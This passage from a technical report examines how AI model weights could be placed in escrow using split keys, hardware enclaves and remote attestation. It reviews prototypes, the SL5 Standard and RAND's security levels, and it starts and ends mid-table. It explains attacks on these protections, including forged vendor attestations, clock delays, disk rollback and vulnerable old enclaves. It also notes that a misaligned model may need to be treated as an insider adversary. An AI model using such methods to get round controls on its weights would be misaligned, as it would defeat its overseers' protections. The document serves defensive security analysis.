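| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% | 44% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% | 5.8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% | 5.0% |

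With three out of five, the risks of a wrongful release and a blocked one are equal. Shamir recommends this kind of quorum, with n = 2k − 1, for keeping a key both secret and recoverable. The holders can still recover the key after losing two of the five shares, and a thief who steals two learns nothing about it. An escrow might instead require four out of five, which lowers the chance of a wrongful release to 0.046% and raises the chance of a blocked one to 8.1%. If a release is blocked only because holders are on holiday, it is delayed until enough of them return.

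A lost share is more serious, as the International Association for Cryptologic Research found in 2025. It had divided the key to its online election among three trustees, all of whom were needed to decrypt the result. One irretrievably lost his share, and the association had to nullify the election, as Schneier reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. It will now require two trustees out of three, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025). With the 10% figures used above, that change would lower the chance of a blocked result from 27% to 2.8% but raise the chance of wrongful decryption from 0.1% to 2.8%. An election can be held again, but if an escrow lost too many shares after the developer had destroyed its own copies, the model could not be recovered.

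The last column shows the limit of this approach. The enclave has to hold the whole key to decrypt the weights, and from then on a thief can attack the enclave instead of the holders. With three out of five, the total risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.99144, or about 5.8%. Requiring all five holders lowers it only to 5.0%, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the hardware. A broken enclave matters less before any release, when the key exists only as shares, unless the holders' servers automatically send their shares to anything with a valid attestation.

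The calculation also assumes that the holders are independent. Withdrawals from Ronin, a blockchain, needed the approval of five out of nine validators. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, one company, Sky Mavis, controlled four of the nine, so Sky Mavis and any one other validator could approve a withdrawal. An attacker reached the company's four keys through a compromised employee, obtained a fifth key, and stole 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital dollar.

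Under a three-of-five rule, the risk of wrongful release more than doubles, from 0.86% to about 1.8%, if there is a 1% chance of an event that compromises all five holders at once, such as a flaw in software they all use.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires two authorised people to approve sensitive operations on protected models and their keys, and recommends rotating this duty to make collusion harder. It also requires the encryption devices that link facilities to come from two different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product does not expose the traffic. An escrow could apply both ideas to its holders. But if both approvers work for the developer, they answer to the same management, so the two-person rule protects against a rogue employee but not against the developer itself.

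### What the holders approve

A share of a key carries no conditions, so it works equally well for a two-week test and for an attack on a power grid. The holders therefore also need to sign a document stating the terms of the release, and the approved software has to enforce those terms.

The approval document should identify the model by a hash of its weights. The enclave's measurement is not enough, because Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose loading program that contains no model and can run many. An approval that named only this program might let the operator load the unrestricted version of a model instead of the restricted one. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the weights once at startup and includes the hash in its attestations. A holder can compare this hash with that of the version the release authority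 evaluated. In an escrow, the enclave would have to compare the hashes after decrypting the weights and before answering any query. If the holders want to check before sending their shares, they can also approve a hash of the encrypted files.

The document should also include the enclave's measurement, so that the key goes only to software that the release authority has inspected. Naming the machine prevents an operator from using one approval on many servers. According to documentation from Anjuna, which supplies software for AWS's enclaves, an enclave's measurements include the identity of the virtual server that launched it, so a key policy can already name one virtual server. That identity comes from AWS's own system, so it is weaker evidence than an identity burned into a chip.

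The purpose of a release is harder to enforce, because no processor can determine whether a request for attack code comes from a tester or a criminal. The holders can enforce part of the purpose through software settings, such as a list of permitted users, a limit on the number of queries or a filter on the answers. These settings have to be part of the measurement or the signed document, or the host operator could change them. Enforcing the rest depends on contracts and on people reviewing the logs.

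Finally, the document needs an expiry and a single-use number. In Porechna's design, each holder ties the terms together by signing a message that contains a hash of the operation, the policy it falls under, the type of operation and the single-use number. An attacker who copies the approval cannot use it for another operation, and the device rejects a second attempt at the same one. Changing the policy or replacing a holder should require the same quorum as a release. Otherwise an administrator who could change the list of holders would have as much power as the AWS administrator in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's example.

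### Expiry and the enclave's clock

The enclave has to check whether a release has expired, but the host operator may control its clock. Intel withdrew SGX's trusted-time function in 2020. An SGX enclave can read a counter in the processor, but the operating system can interrupt the enclave and change the counter before the enclave resumes.

Triad tries to solve this by having a group of enclaves keep time together, with occasional help from a remote time server. Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne (2025), in *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*, rebuilt Triad and attacked it. The host cannot read the encrypted messages between the enclave and the time server, but it can delay them. To set the speed of its clock, the enclave asks the server to wait for various periods before replying, and compares these periods with its own counter.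 The enclave's clock runs slow if the host delays only the replies that follow long waits, and fast if it delays only those that follow short waits. A fast clock also affects enclaves on honest machines, because each enclave adopts the latest time it hears from the others.

A slow clock is dangerous for an escrow because it prolongs a release, while a fast clock is only a nuisance that ends the release early. A separate security chip may not keep reliable time either. According to Bettinger and colleagues, an attacker who owns the machine can configure such a chip to drift by up to 32.5%. If it ran slow by that much, a 14-day release could last almost 21 days.

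In *TriHaRd*, Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025) propose a replacement in which the enclaves compare their clocks but never adopt one another's time. An enclave whose clock differs from too many of the others, or from the time server's, stops giving out the time. This works as long as an attacker controls fewer than half of the machines. In an escrow, one host operator may run all the machines, so comparing their clocks would prove little.

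The large models that an escrow is most likely to hold run in confidential virtual machines, which have better clocks. Intel's TDX reports an error if the hypervisor shifts the timestamp counter. AMD's SecureTSC feature keeps the counter rising steadily whatever the hypervisor does.

A counter measures only elapsed time, so the holders could approve a duration instead of an end date, such as 14 days from when the enclave sends its request. The enclave could start counting at that point. If the host held back the approval for a month, the approval would have expired by the time it arrived. When the enclave restarts, it loses both the count and the key and has to request a new release.

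### Restored states and revocation

If the enclave saved the key and the remaining time to disk, it could continue after a crash, but the host operator could copy the disk on the first day and restore that copy on the fourteenth. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) explains that an enclave protects a program only while it is running. Once the power is off, someone can replace its stored data with an older version without detection. Encryption does not prevent this, because the old data was correctly encrypted when the enclave wrote it.

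*Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that blocks an account after ten wrong passwords and keeps the count on disk. An attacker can get unlimited guesses by repeatedly crashing the enclave and restoring the disk to its state before the last attempt. The same attack would defeat a limit on the number of queries to a model. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose licences for AI chips that run out after a set amount of computation. These licences do not need a clock, but the attack would defeat them too if the chip stored its count where the operator could restore an earlier value.

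Chu and colleagues distinguish between detecting a restored state and recovering from it. A program that can only detect the restored state has to stop, so an attacker can still shut it down. Their system, Rollbaccine, copies each disk write to other machines, from which the program can recover the lost data. It slowed most of their tests by no more than 19%, although one test that imitated a mail server lost 71% of its throughput. An escrow could often rely on detection alone, since a model that stops is safer than one that runs on an expired permission. Chu and colleagues note that neither approach helps a program that takes the time from a dishonest host.

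The key service needs protection against rollback to an old state even more than the enclave does, because it has to remember which single-use numbers it has accepted and which permissions the release authority has withdrawn. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. The operator retires an enclave program because of a security flaw, but nobody removes its measurement from the approved list. The attacker starts the old program, which still passes the check, and exploits the flaw to gain access to the decrypted weights. Even after the measurement is removed, restoring an old copy of the key service's disk would put it back on the list. If each holder keeps its own records on its own equipment, an attacker has to restore the old state at a quorum of holders.

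People also forget to revoke permissions. Ronin's attacker obtained the fifth approval this way. According to Ronin's *Community Alert*, another organisation had allowed Sky Mavis to sign transactions on its behalf in November 2021 to cope with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. An expiry date would have cancelled the permission automatically.

*EigenAI* divides time into epochs, each with its own key, and its key service refuses requests for keys from retired epochs. This would have a limited effect on model weights, because a thief who has a data key and a copy of the files encrypted with it can still read them after the key changes. Changing only the wrapping key achieves even less, since the data key stays the same. To make a leaked data key useless, the escrow has to re-encrypt the weights with a new data key before the thief obtains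 the old files.

Revocation also has no effect on an enclave that already has the key and can no longer receive messages, and the host operator can cut the connection. The holders can limit the damage by granting a two-week release one day at a time. If they stop renewing it, the enclave's software erases the key within a day, whether or not any message arrives. However, the holders must be available much more often. If three of five holders must approve each renewal, and each has a 10% chance of being unavailable on a given day, the chance that at least one of the 13 renewals fails is about 11%. The key service must also come online every day, which loses part of the benefit of keeping it offline.

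## What has been built on today's chips?

Engineers have built systems that send a model or its key to an enclave only after checking the enclave's attestation. The Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security published an early one in November 2023. In their design, the model stops if the operator cuts the network connection, so the operator cannot prolong an old permission by going offline.

### A leased model with an off-switch

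The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a design in which a custodian leases a model to a borrower without giving the borrower access to the weights. The custodian also wants trustworthy reports of how much the borrower uses the model and an off-switch that the borrower cannot remove. The institute suggests that the United States might one day lease models to its allies on these terms.

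Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* explains how the company's AIGovTool software works. The borrower starts a server program in an Intel SGX enclave, with no model loaded. The program contacts the custodian's server and sends its attestation, and the two agree on an encryption key that nobody else can read. The custodian then sends the whole model over this encrypted connection, instead of sending a key to decrypt files already on the borrower's machine.

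The custodian also sets a query budget. Before each query, the enclave checks with the custodian's server that the user has budget left. A user who runs out has to ask for more, and the custodian can refuse. The off-switch relies on the same check. If the custodian shuts down its server, the enclave gets no approvals and rejects every query.

This makes revocation much simpler, because the enclave stops answering queries unless it has permission to continue. If the custodian's server counts the queries, the borrower also can't reset the count by restoring an old disk. But the server must be online for every query, so anyone who can take it offline can stop the model. The switch also only blocks queries. Unless the software erases the weights too, they stay in the enclave's memory, and the borrower can keep attacking the enclave after the lease ends.

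The demonstration used COVIDNet, a small model that looks for signs of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. It showed a user running out of queries and a custodian switching the model off, but did not test whether a determined borrower could extract the weights. The security firm Quarkslab had audited BlindAI, the older software on which Mithril built the tool. But the Future of Life Institute said the result was not necessarily deployable as it stood, because it ran on ordinary Intel processors, which are slow for AI, and because some hardware attacks still needed countermeasures.

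Mithril Security had already stopped maintaining BlindAI when it described the project. Its next system, BlindLlama, dealt with the speed problem by supporting GPUs. But Mithril used it mainly for a chat assistant that hides users' data from the model's provider, which is the reverse of hiding a model from its user.

The prototype also falls short of an escrow because the custodian owns the model and alone decides who may use it. An escrow would have to split that role. The developer could supply an encrypted model and an outside body could run the server that approves its use, so that neither could release the model without the other.

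### Keys for models on customers' machines

Later work has a commercial purpose. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, explains that customers increasingly ask AI companies to let them run valuable models on infrastructure the customers control. Some need the model to stay in their own country. Once the weights leave the developer's servers, a contract alone cannot prevent the customer from copying them.

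NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* requires a system for this purpose to withhold the model key unless fresh evidence about the processor, GPU, firmware and launch settings all matches the policy. The model provider writes the policy, and a "key-management authority" carries it out. For the most sensitive deployments, NVIDIA suggests the parties may also want a source code review or a third-party audit.

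An outside body could be the release authority, but it has no discretion if it only carries out someone else's policy. A release authority needs the power to refuse a request even from approved software on approved hardware, because the intended use may still be unacceptable.

The Weight Custody Manifest comes closer to this. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released it in September 2026 as an open specification with a software kit. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, told Pogorelec that it "protects the model from the customer". In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Siddique describes the manifest as a document that identifies a model's weights and states the conditions for unlocking them. The conditions include the measurements of the approved serving software and the hardware evidence that the enclave must supply. The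 model's builder and the custodian who runs the key service both sign the document.

The key service releases the model key only to an enclave whose attestation matches the manifest. It also keeps its own record of which manifest it has approved. Without this record, an attacker could write a permissive manifest, sign it with newly made keys and present it with the request, and the signatures would be valid even though they came from someone other than the authorised signers.

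Permission must be renewed at intervals, and if a renewal lapses, the enclave must stop serving the model and erase its key. Siddique notes that the deployer must connect this rule to the serving software and a suitable clock. An escrow would also need to erase the decrypted weights, since an enclave that has already loaded the model no longer needs the key to run it.

Pogorelec reports that OPAQUE says it has tried this key release on an H100 GPU and on servers with AMD and Intel enclaves in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The company also says two independent builds of its software kit gave identical output across 5,948 files. Identical builds are useful to a release authority because they let an inspector confirm that a program comes from the source code the inspector has read.

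The public demonstration proves much less. According to Pogorelec, it runs the key service and the model's side in one ordinary Python process, with made-up attestations and a placeholder key. In Siddique's own run, the service released the placeholder key for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. The software also passes all 91 of the specification's tests, which cover signatures, the release decision, behaviour while the model is running and the treatment of derived models. These tests use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on GPUs, and Siddique calls them a self-test, not an independent certification. The tests are good evidence that the rules work as written, but the evidence that the system works on real chips comes from OPAQUE itself.

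OPAQUE acknowledges two further limits. A measurement identifies the software but does not show that it is safe, so if the approved program contains a function that exports the weights, the enclave will run it. A valid signature also looks the same whether it comes from a genuine chip or from an attacker who has extracted the chip's signing key. OPAQUE refers readers to the published research on physical attacks and does not claim to have solved the problem.

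The two signatures could still be the basis of an escrow. If the custodian were a release authority, the developer could not approve new serving software alone, and the custodian could decline to sign a manifest or renew a permission. But the manifest applies to weights that leave the builder's servers, so a developer that kept a readable copy on its own servers could ignore the custodian. The custodian would also hold the whole decryption key unless it and the developer split the key.

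### The SL5 Standard's Weight Enclaves

The Weight Enclaves in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* are for the opposite case, in which the model never leaves the developer. They are rooms or buildings full of computers, cut off from outside networks. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants AI laboratories to be able by 2028 or 2029 to withstand attacks by the most capable states. It assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for several years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

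The standard divides a laboratory's most sensitive network into two parts. A Weight Enclave runs everything that needs direct access to the weights, including training, answering queries, fine-tuning and research on the model's internal workings. Researchers' other systems are on a wider network, which is itself disconnected from the internet. The wider network can send queries to the enclave and receive answers, but it cannot read the weights.

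Only software that the laboratory has tested and signed may run inside. The accelerators must check the signature before running any code, including the small routines that perform individual calculations. An attacker who controls the host machine could still send out the weights by running approved routines in sequence, for example one that copies a block of memory and then one that writes a block to an output. To prevent this, the standard proposes that either the accelerator's firmware enforce an approved order of operations, or the laboratory combine routines into larger ones and verify that these leak nothing, alone or in combination.

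Each Weight Enclave must stay within one facility. A laboratory can have several, but it may not connect them directly by network and must use encrypted disks for large transfers between them. The Task Force acknowledges that this may make it infeasible to train one model across distant sites. It speculates that separate sites could instead train in parallel and exchange their updates by physical delivery once a day.

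The most distinctive requirement is a limit on outbound bandwidth, enforced by hardware at the boundary, so that copying the whole model would take impractically long even if nobody noticed the theft. This works because a large model's weights take up far more space than its answers. To stay under the limit, the laboratory can remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its responses or summarise results before sending them out. The standard does not specify the limit, because the appropriate value depends on the size of the model and the attackers the laboratory expects.

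The cap is valuable for an escrow because it does not rely on attestation or memory encryption. An intruder who broke a chip-level enclave over the network would still have to move terabytes through the capped connection. Chip-level protection is still needed against people who can reach the machines, and the standard requires accelerators that can block the host's access without relying on the main processor. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs fall short of this, according to the standard, which lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

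The standard requires an air gap from external networks, so an outside release authority could not send a key to a Weight Enclave online. It would have to install its own key device in the facility or have someone carry each approval in. If approvals were carried in, daily renewals would require daily deliveries, and each would have to pass the standard's screening of incoming data. A device in the facility would be quicker, but it would be in a building the developer controls.

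The standard also leaves every decision about release with the laboratory. The laboratory designates which models need protection, and its chief security officer or site security manager certifies the facility. The Task Force itself asks whether private self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the standard, though the acknowledgements do not imply their endorsement. It is a preliminary draft (version 0.1, March 2026). It focuses on requirements that take years to meet, such as those for buildings and chips, and describes facilities that laboratories should plan for rather than existing ones.

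### Services that protect users' data

Enclaves and attestation are already in everyday use for a different purpose. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Google's Private AI Compute and WhatsApp's Private Processing run AI models on remote servers, and use isolated hardware and attestation to keep the companies' own staff from reading what users send.

AI developers have started to offer similar protection to businesses. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the Canadian developer Cohere uses confidential computing to keep customers' data hidden from both the cloud provider and Cohere itself. Cohere plans to publish all the software that serves the model, so independent auditors can check that it does not log, export or leak data.

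Much of this carries over to an escrow. The key service in an escrow checks an enclave's attestation before sending a key, just as the user's device in a private-AI service checks the server's attestation before sending a request. Both can use much the same code to verify certificates, compare measurements and encrypt a secret for one particular enclave. Auditors who look for software that leaks requests can also look for software that leaks weights. The two uses also share weaknesses, such as the relay flaw that SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes in WhatsApp's service.

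But the success of these services is weak evidence of how well they would protect weights from the company running them, because that company usually owns the model and already has a readable copy. The consequences of a breach also differ. Someone who breaks into one server of a private-AI service may see the requests that pass through it, but the operator can limit the damage by deleting each request after answering it. The weights have to stay in memory for as long as the model runs, and every server running the model holds the same ones, so breaking into a single server could be enough to steal the model permanently.

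Privacy and escrow also conflict over logging. NVIDIA's list requires a system to record attestations and key releases without recording prompts or responses, which makes sense for protecting customers. But a release authority that has approved a model for defensive security research may need to know whether someone is using it to write attacks. It could have the enclave store queries for later inspection, which would reduce users' privacy. Alternatively, a program inside the enclave could examine the queries and report only suspicious ones, but the authority would then rely on that program to recognise misuse.

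### Who can withhold a key today

None of these projects involves a frontier developer giving an outside body the power to withhold a model's key. Such an agreement could exist without an announcement, but developers' public commitments to outside scrutiny are easily mistaken for one. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess its models during training as well as before launch. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company named no partner and set no terms of access. Testers who find a dangerous capability can warn OpenAI, the government or the public. They could block the model's use only if OpenAI also gave them control of a key or a binding right to refuse.

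Software that releases a key to an attested enclave runs on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, according to OPAQUE, so it is probably not the main obstacle. A developer would still have to give up its own readable copies of the model, find a custodian it trusts with the key who is independent enough to say no, and accept refusals that cost it money.

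## Who has to be trusted?

An escrow relies on other parties besides an independent custodian. Most of them could defeat it alone, through dishonesty or error, without any key-holder's agreement.

| Party | What it has to do | What one failure would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Chip vendor | Build the isolation correctly and guard its signing keys | An imitation enclave passes attestation and receives the decryption key |
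| Firmware authors | Leave no exploitable flaw in the chip's security code | An attacker reads a running enclave or extracts the key that signs its reports |
| Host operator | Keep physical attackers away from the machine | Someone with tools reads the weights from a running machine |
| Enclave programmer | Write software that gives out only answers | The approved program leaks the weights while its attestation remains valid |
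| Build system | Compile the inspected source code without changing it | Malicious code enters the enclave although the source code is clean |
| Key-holders | Guard their shares and refuse improper requests | One corrupt holder achieves little, but a corrupt quorum can release the model |
| Developer | Destroy every readable copy of the weights | A single forgotten backup makes the escrow pointless |

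An ordinary rented server would require trust in more parties. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), of the company Confidential.ai, explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* that users of an SEV-SNP enclave do not have to trust the hypervisor, the cloud company's management software or its other customers. They still have to trust whoever physically hosts the machine, which is usually the same company that runs the hypervisor. The host can also switch the machine off at any time, but in an escrow this only delays a permitted use.

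The key-holders have to be trusted for as long as the model is dangerous. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief can copy the encrypted weights now and wait for the key service or the cipher to fail. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* treats a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat, so an escrow's designers may have to treat the enclosed model as a possible adversary.

### The vendor's signing keys

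An attestation is convincing because its chain of certificates ends with the chip vendor, so the vendor could forge one. It would generate a key pair on an ordinary computer and certify the public key as belonging to a genuine chip. It would then sign a report containing the approved measurement, the verifier's nonce and a temporary public key of its own. The key service would accept the report and send the decryption key to a machine with no enclave. Gloria Z points out that anyone who obtains a chip's secret key, or the power to certify one, could in principle do the same.

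Public information about who holds these secrets is incomplete. According to Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, only Intel has the private keys at the top of SGX's certificate chain, and users have to trust Intel to store them safely and use them only as documented. According to older documents described in heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, Intel also generates a root provisioning key for each processor, burns it into the chip and keeps a copy in a hardware security module. The chip's attestation credentials derive from this key. Intel no longer publishes documentation about the key.

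Each chip also has a root seal key, which enclaves use to protect data they save to disk. Intel says that it removes all traces of this key from its systems after manufacture, but outsiders have to trust that claim. AMD also holds some key material centrally. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes an AMD service that manages a seed for each registered cloud company and uses it to derive keys that can sign attestations on that company's machines.

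*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) notes that a single malicious employee could compromise a component that ends up in many products. A designer could add a hidden function to a block of circuitry, or a factory could alter the design during fabrication. Open chip designs would help with hidden functions added by a designer, but an auditor would still have to confirm that the factory followed the design.

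The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that a spy agency working with a manufacturer could add a fake enclave to a network, perhaps without detection, but could not necessarily decrypt what a genuine enclave is already running. This limit is less reassuring for an escrow than for most systems, because the fake enclave can request the model's key. It would still need the encrypted files and an approval. If the holders' servers respond automatically to any valid attestation, a forged report is enough to get the approval. If people approve each release, the forger has to substitute its own report for one they are expecting, which probably requires help from the host operator.

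An escrow that relies on one vendor for the processor and another for the GPU fails if either vendor does, because the two do not check each other. Someone who forged a report from the processor's vendor would obtain the key, and could attach a genuine GPU to pass the other check. A forged GPU report could cause a genuine processor enclave to send the weights to a fake GPU.

A vendor can also lose control of its keys through firmware flaws. Asad and colleagues report that researchers combined several such flaws to extract the root attestation seed from first-generation SEV-SNP processors, which let them forge attestation reports for those chips.

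### Why published source code is not enough

The release authority inspects source code but approves the hash of a compiled program, and it can't tell from the hash whether the program came from that source. If the developer compiles the program, it could add a function that copies out the weights, and the enclave would still produce a valid attestation for the altered version. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to verify the compiled program as well as read the source.

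An outsider who breaks into the build system could do the same damage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk showing that some tools for building SGX enclaves came from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection. An attacker on the network could have inserted malware into those tools.

The most direct remedy is a reproducible build. Each party compiles the same source code on its own computers, and they compare the results. A single different byte changes the hash, so the parties have to fix every input, including the compiler version, the libraries and any timestamps. They have to do this for the program, the container that packages it with its libraries, and the final enclave image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend removing unnecessary outside software, which leaves less to inspect and rebuild.

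Gloria Z notes that full reproducibility is still not the norm. Cloud companies make this harder because some of their own code runs inside the enclave. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, gives two examples. Google publishes the firmware that starts its confidential virtual machines, but it doesn't publish the source code and uses private tools for the build. Microsoft has published the source of a similar layer but offers no way to reproduce the build. A release authority could therefore be able to rebuild its own program but not the cloud company's code beneath it.

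When the parties cannot reproduce a build, they have several weaker options:

- **Binary analysis.** Specialists compare the compiled program with its source code, using tools such as BinDiff. A small malicious change may escape them.
- **A trusted builder.** A service such as GitHub Actions compiles the program and signs a statement of which source it used. The parties then have to trust the service.
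- **An attested build.** *Kettle* (2026) runs the build inside a confidential virtual machine, whose hardware signs a report linking the result to a particular version of the source and particular packages. This adds no new hardware vendor if the escrow already uses the same chips, but a forged attestation could then defeat both the build check and the enclave.

The developer may also refuse to show outsiders its serving software, which can contain valuable techniques. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes that one enclave build the private code and another audit it, so that outsiders see only attested results. The paper acknowledges that outsiders must be able to verify the builder and auditor against public code. Otherwise, they must trust whoever supplies the expected measurements for those two programs.

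An escrow has an advantage over a public service here because only a few parties need convincing. The developer could show the release authority the source code in confidence, and both could rebuild it without publishing anything.

### What a government could demand

An honest company may still receive a legal order to help a government. The US government can demand records through a national security letter, which comes with a gag order, so a cloud company that received one could not tell its customer. The Ritual essay reports that the government issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023.

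The essay also argues that a government could compel a cloud company to use its control of the network, the hypervisor and firmware updates to capture data around an enclave. It could also compel a chip vendor to disclose the signing keys of individual chips. According to the essay, neither would be enough alone, but together they would defeat the enclave.

Much of this is conjecture. The author calls the claim about vendors speculative because it depends on Intel and AMD keeping root keys for every chip they sell. The older Intel documents support that assumption for the provisioning key, but Intel denies keeping the seal key. The 11,000 letters show that secret demands are routine, but they don't show that any of them concerned an enclave. US law limits these letters to certain records, such as subscriber and billing details, so an order for signing keys or altered firmware would probably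 need a different legal basis.

Jurisdiction is a problem even without a known case. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, so an escrow could have key-holders in five countries and still depend on vendors subject to one government. Gloria Z thinks relying only on vendors from one country would probably be unacceptable for an international treaty.

Running the model with more operators in more countries would not solve this. The Ritual essay explains that additional operators strengthen integrity, the assurance that nobody has altered the results, because one honest operator can expose a false answer. But they weaken secrecy, because the model can be stolen from any operator that holds a copy. If each of five operators has an independent 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that all five are corrupt, leaving nobody to expose a false answer, is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million.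 The chance that at least one is corrupt and can leak the weights is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, compared with 5% for a single operator.

Operators could instead divide the computation so that none of them sees all the data, but according to the essay, this would substantially slow the computation and increase network traffic. For an escrow, it is more practical to spread the key shares over several countries, since one share reveals nothing, and to run the decrypted model in as few places as possible.

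### RAND's scale of attackers

People discussing model theft usually describe attackers using a scale from the US research organisation RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts to identify 38 methods of attack and define five security levels.

| Level | Attackers the system should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort |
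| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

SL4 calls for enclaves when they are available and sets three conditions. The enclave must resist physical attacks, the encryption key must originate in the enclave and stay there, and the enclave must run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's responses. RAND noted in 2024 that GPU enclaves did not meet the condition on physical attacks. An escrow does not meet the condition on keys if its key-holders send in the key from outside. SL4 also requires all software to satisfy SLSA, a build-security standard, although RAND warns that this does not rule out malicious source code.

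For SL5, RAND goes further and recommends that models in production run on a device like a hardware security module that stores the weights themselves. The device could answer queries and perform limited fine-tuning, but its hardware would prevent it from outputting the weights. RAND knew of no such device and considered SL5 unattainable at the time.

Even a perfect enclave would be only part of the defence. RAND asks for four independent layers at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a valuable next step, but disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

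RAND's estimates also make the 10% chance of compromise per holder in the earlier quorum example look optimistic for a poorly protected organisation. For an average technology company with basic security, the experts put the chance that bribery would help a single SL3-type operation get closer to the weights at 60–80%, and above 80% for a top-priority state operation. These figures do not translate directly into the chance of obtaining a key share. But if each of five holders had a 70% chance of being compromised, an attacker would obtain the three shares needed 84% of the time, which is worse than relying on a single holder. Splitting the key this way only helps if each holder is less than 50% likely to be compromised.

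Later work has extended the scale. The *SL5 Standard* also covers AI research and software, as well as models' inputs and outputs, and aims to let laboratories activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. An escrow leaves algorithmic insights, the techniques behind AI progress, with the developer. A later RAND report applies five levels to these insights and finds them much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's expertise.

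Actual security appears to be well below the top of the scale. In an undated talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, who co-wrote the standard, estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She added that none of this is publicly stated.

RAND wrote its security levels for companies that want to protect their own model weights. The levels cover a disgruntled employee, but none covers a developer whose management decides to break the escrow.

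### A dishonest employee and a state that owns the building

These two attackers face very different obstacles to physical access. A cloud employee has to bring equipment past guards, attach it to the right machine and remove it before anyone notices. The Ritual essay describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. It argues that such an attack would involve a chain of people, any of whom might leave traces or report it. RAND's SL4 measures add a requirement that one or two people cannot reach the machines without further approval.

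A state that owns the building employs the guards, and it can work on a machine for months, destroy several while practising, and order the staff to stay silent. RAND warns that most of its analysis assumes a foreign state stealing weights in secret, and that companies will find it significantly harder to protect weights from intelligence services using state power on their own soil. Rival states sharing an escrow therefore can't rely on the physical host to be honest, as the AMD design requires. The release authority would need its own guards at the site or hardware that resists tampering by its owner.

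### Is trust removed or only moved?

Sceptics say that enclaves move the need for trust to the chip vendors rather than removing it. Gloria Z concludes this about any system that outsiders cannot audit. Asad and colleagues favour the technology but agree that SEV-SNP "trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one". A release authority that doubts a developer's promises may have little more reason to believe a chip company that says it has erased a key.

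*Double Blind Evals* (2026), a paper on confidential testing of AI models, accepts that users cannot rebuild the vendor's firmware, but argues that an operator cannot use it to target a particular victim because every user of the hardware gets the same firmware. The chip also ties its firmware version to the key that signs its reports, so a verifier can reject old versions. The remaining danger is that the cloud company and the vendor collude, and the paper leaves users to judge whether the two have enough incentive to do so.

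Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer quoted in the Ritual essay, makes a similar economic argument. She thinks the technology's purpose is "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive", and that it is a mistake to expect it to remove all need to trust the host. She also argues that one whistleblower could destroy a cloud company's business.

The reply is convincing for a dishonest administrator, who can no longer copy the model directly from memory. It is less convincing for a vendor that holds the signing keys. Even if every customer runs the same firmware, the vendor could forge an attestation report for one victim, and few employees would need to know. The economic argument also assumes that whoever abuses the trust has a business to lose, which is not true of an intelligence agency.

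Detection may also come too late. If a forged enclave replaced an approved one, the intended user might complain that no key had arrived, and the key service's log would show that it had sent one. The holders could then investigate, but the thief would already be able to decrypt the weights.

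## What does a valid attestation leave unproved?

If the chip vendor is honest, the processor has no flaws and the attestation's signature is genuine, the release authority has good evidence that a real chip loaded the approved software. It still does not know whose building the chip is in, and the machine that requested the key may not be the one that produced the attestation.

### Location and custody

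An attestation identifies the processor model, its firmware version and the software it launched. *Mind the Gap*, an essay by Flashbots, which runs blockchain services in enclaves, points out that an attestation contains no evidence of where the processor is. For example, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the essay by a Ritual employee, anyone can run the firmware that Google publishes for its confidential virtual machines on their own Intel server. The resulting attestation looks exactly like one from Google's data centres. If a key service sent the decryption key to such a server, the owner could tap its memory undisturbed and read out the weights.

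The large cloud companies differ in what they sign to rule this out. The table follows the Ritual essay's comparison.

| Service | Who vouches that the machine is in the company's cloud | Drawback for an escrow |
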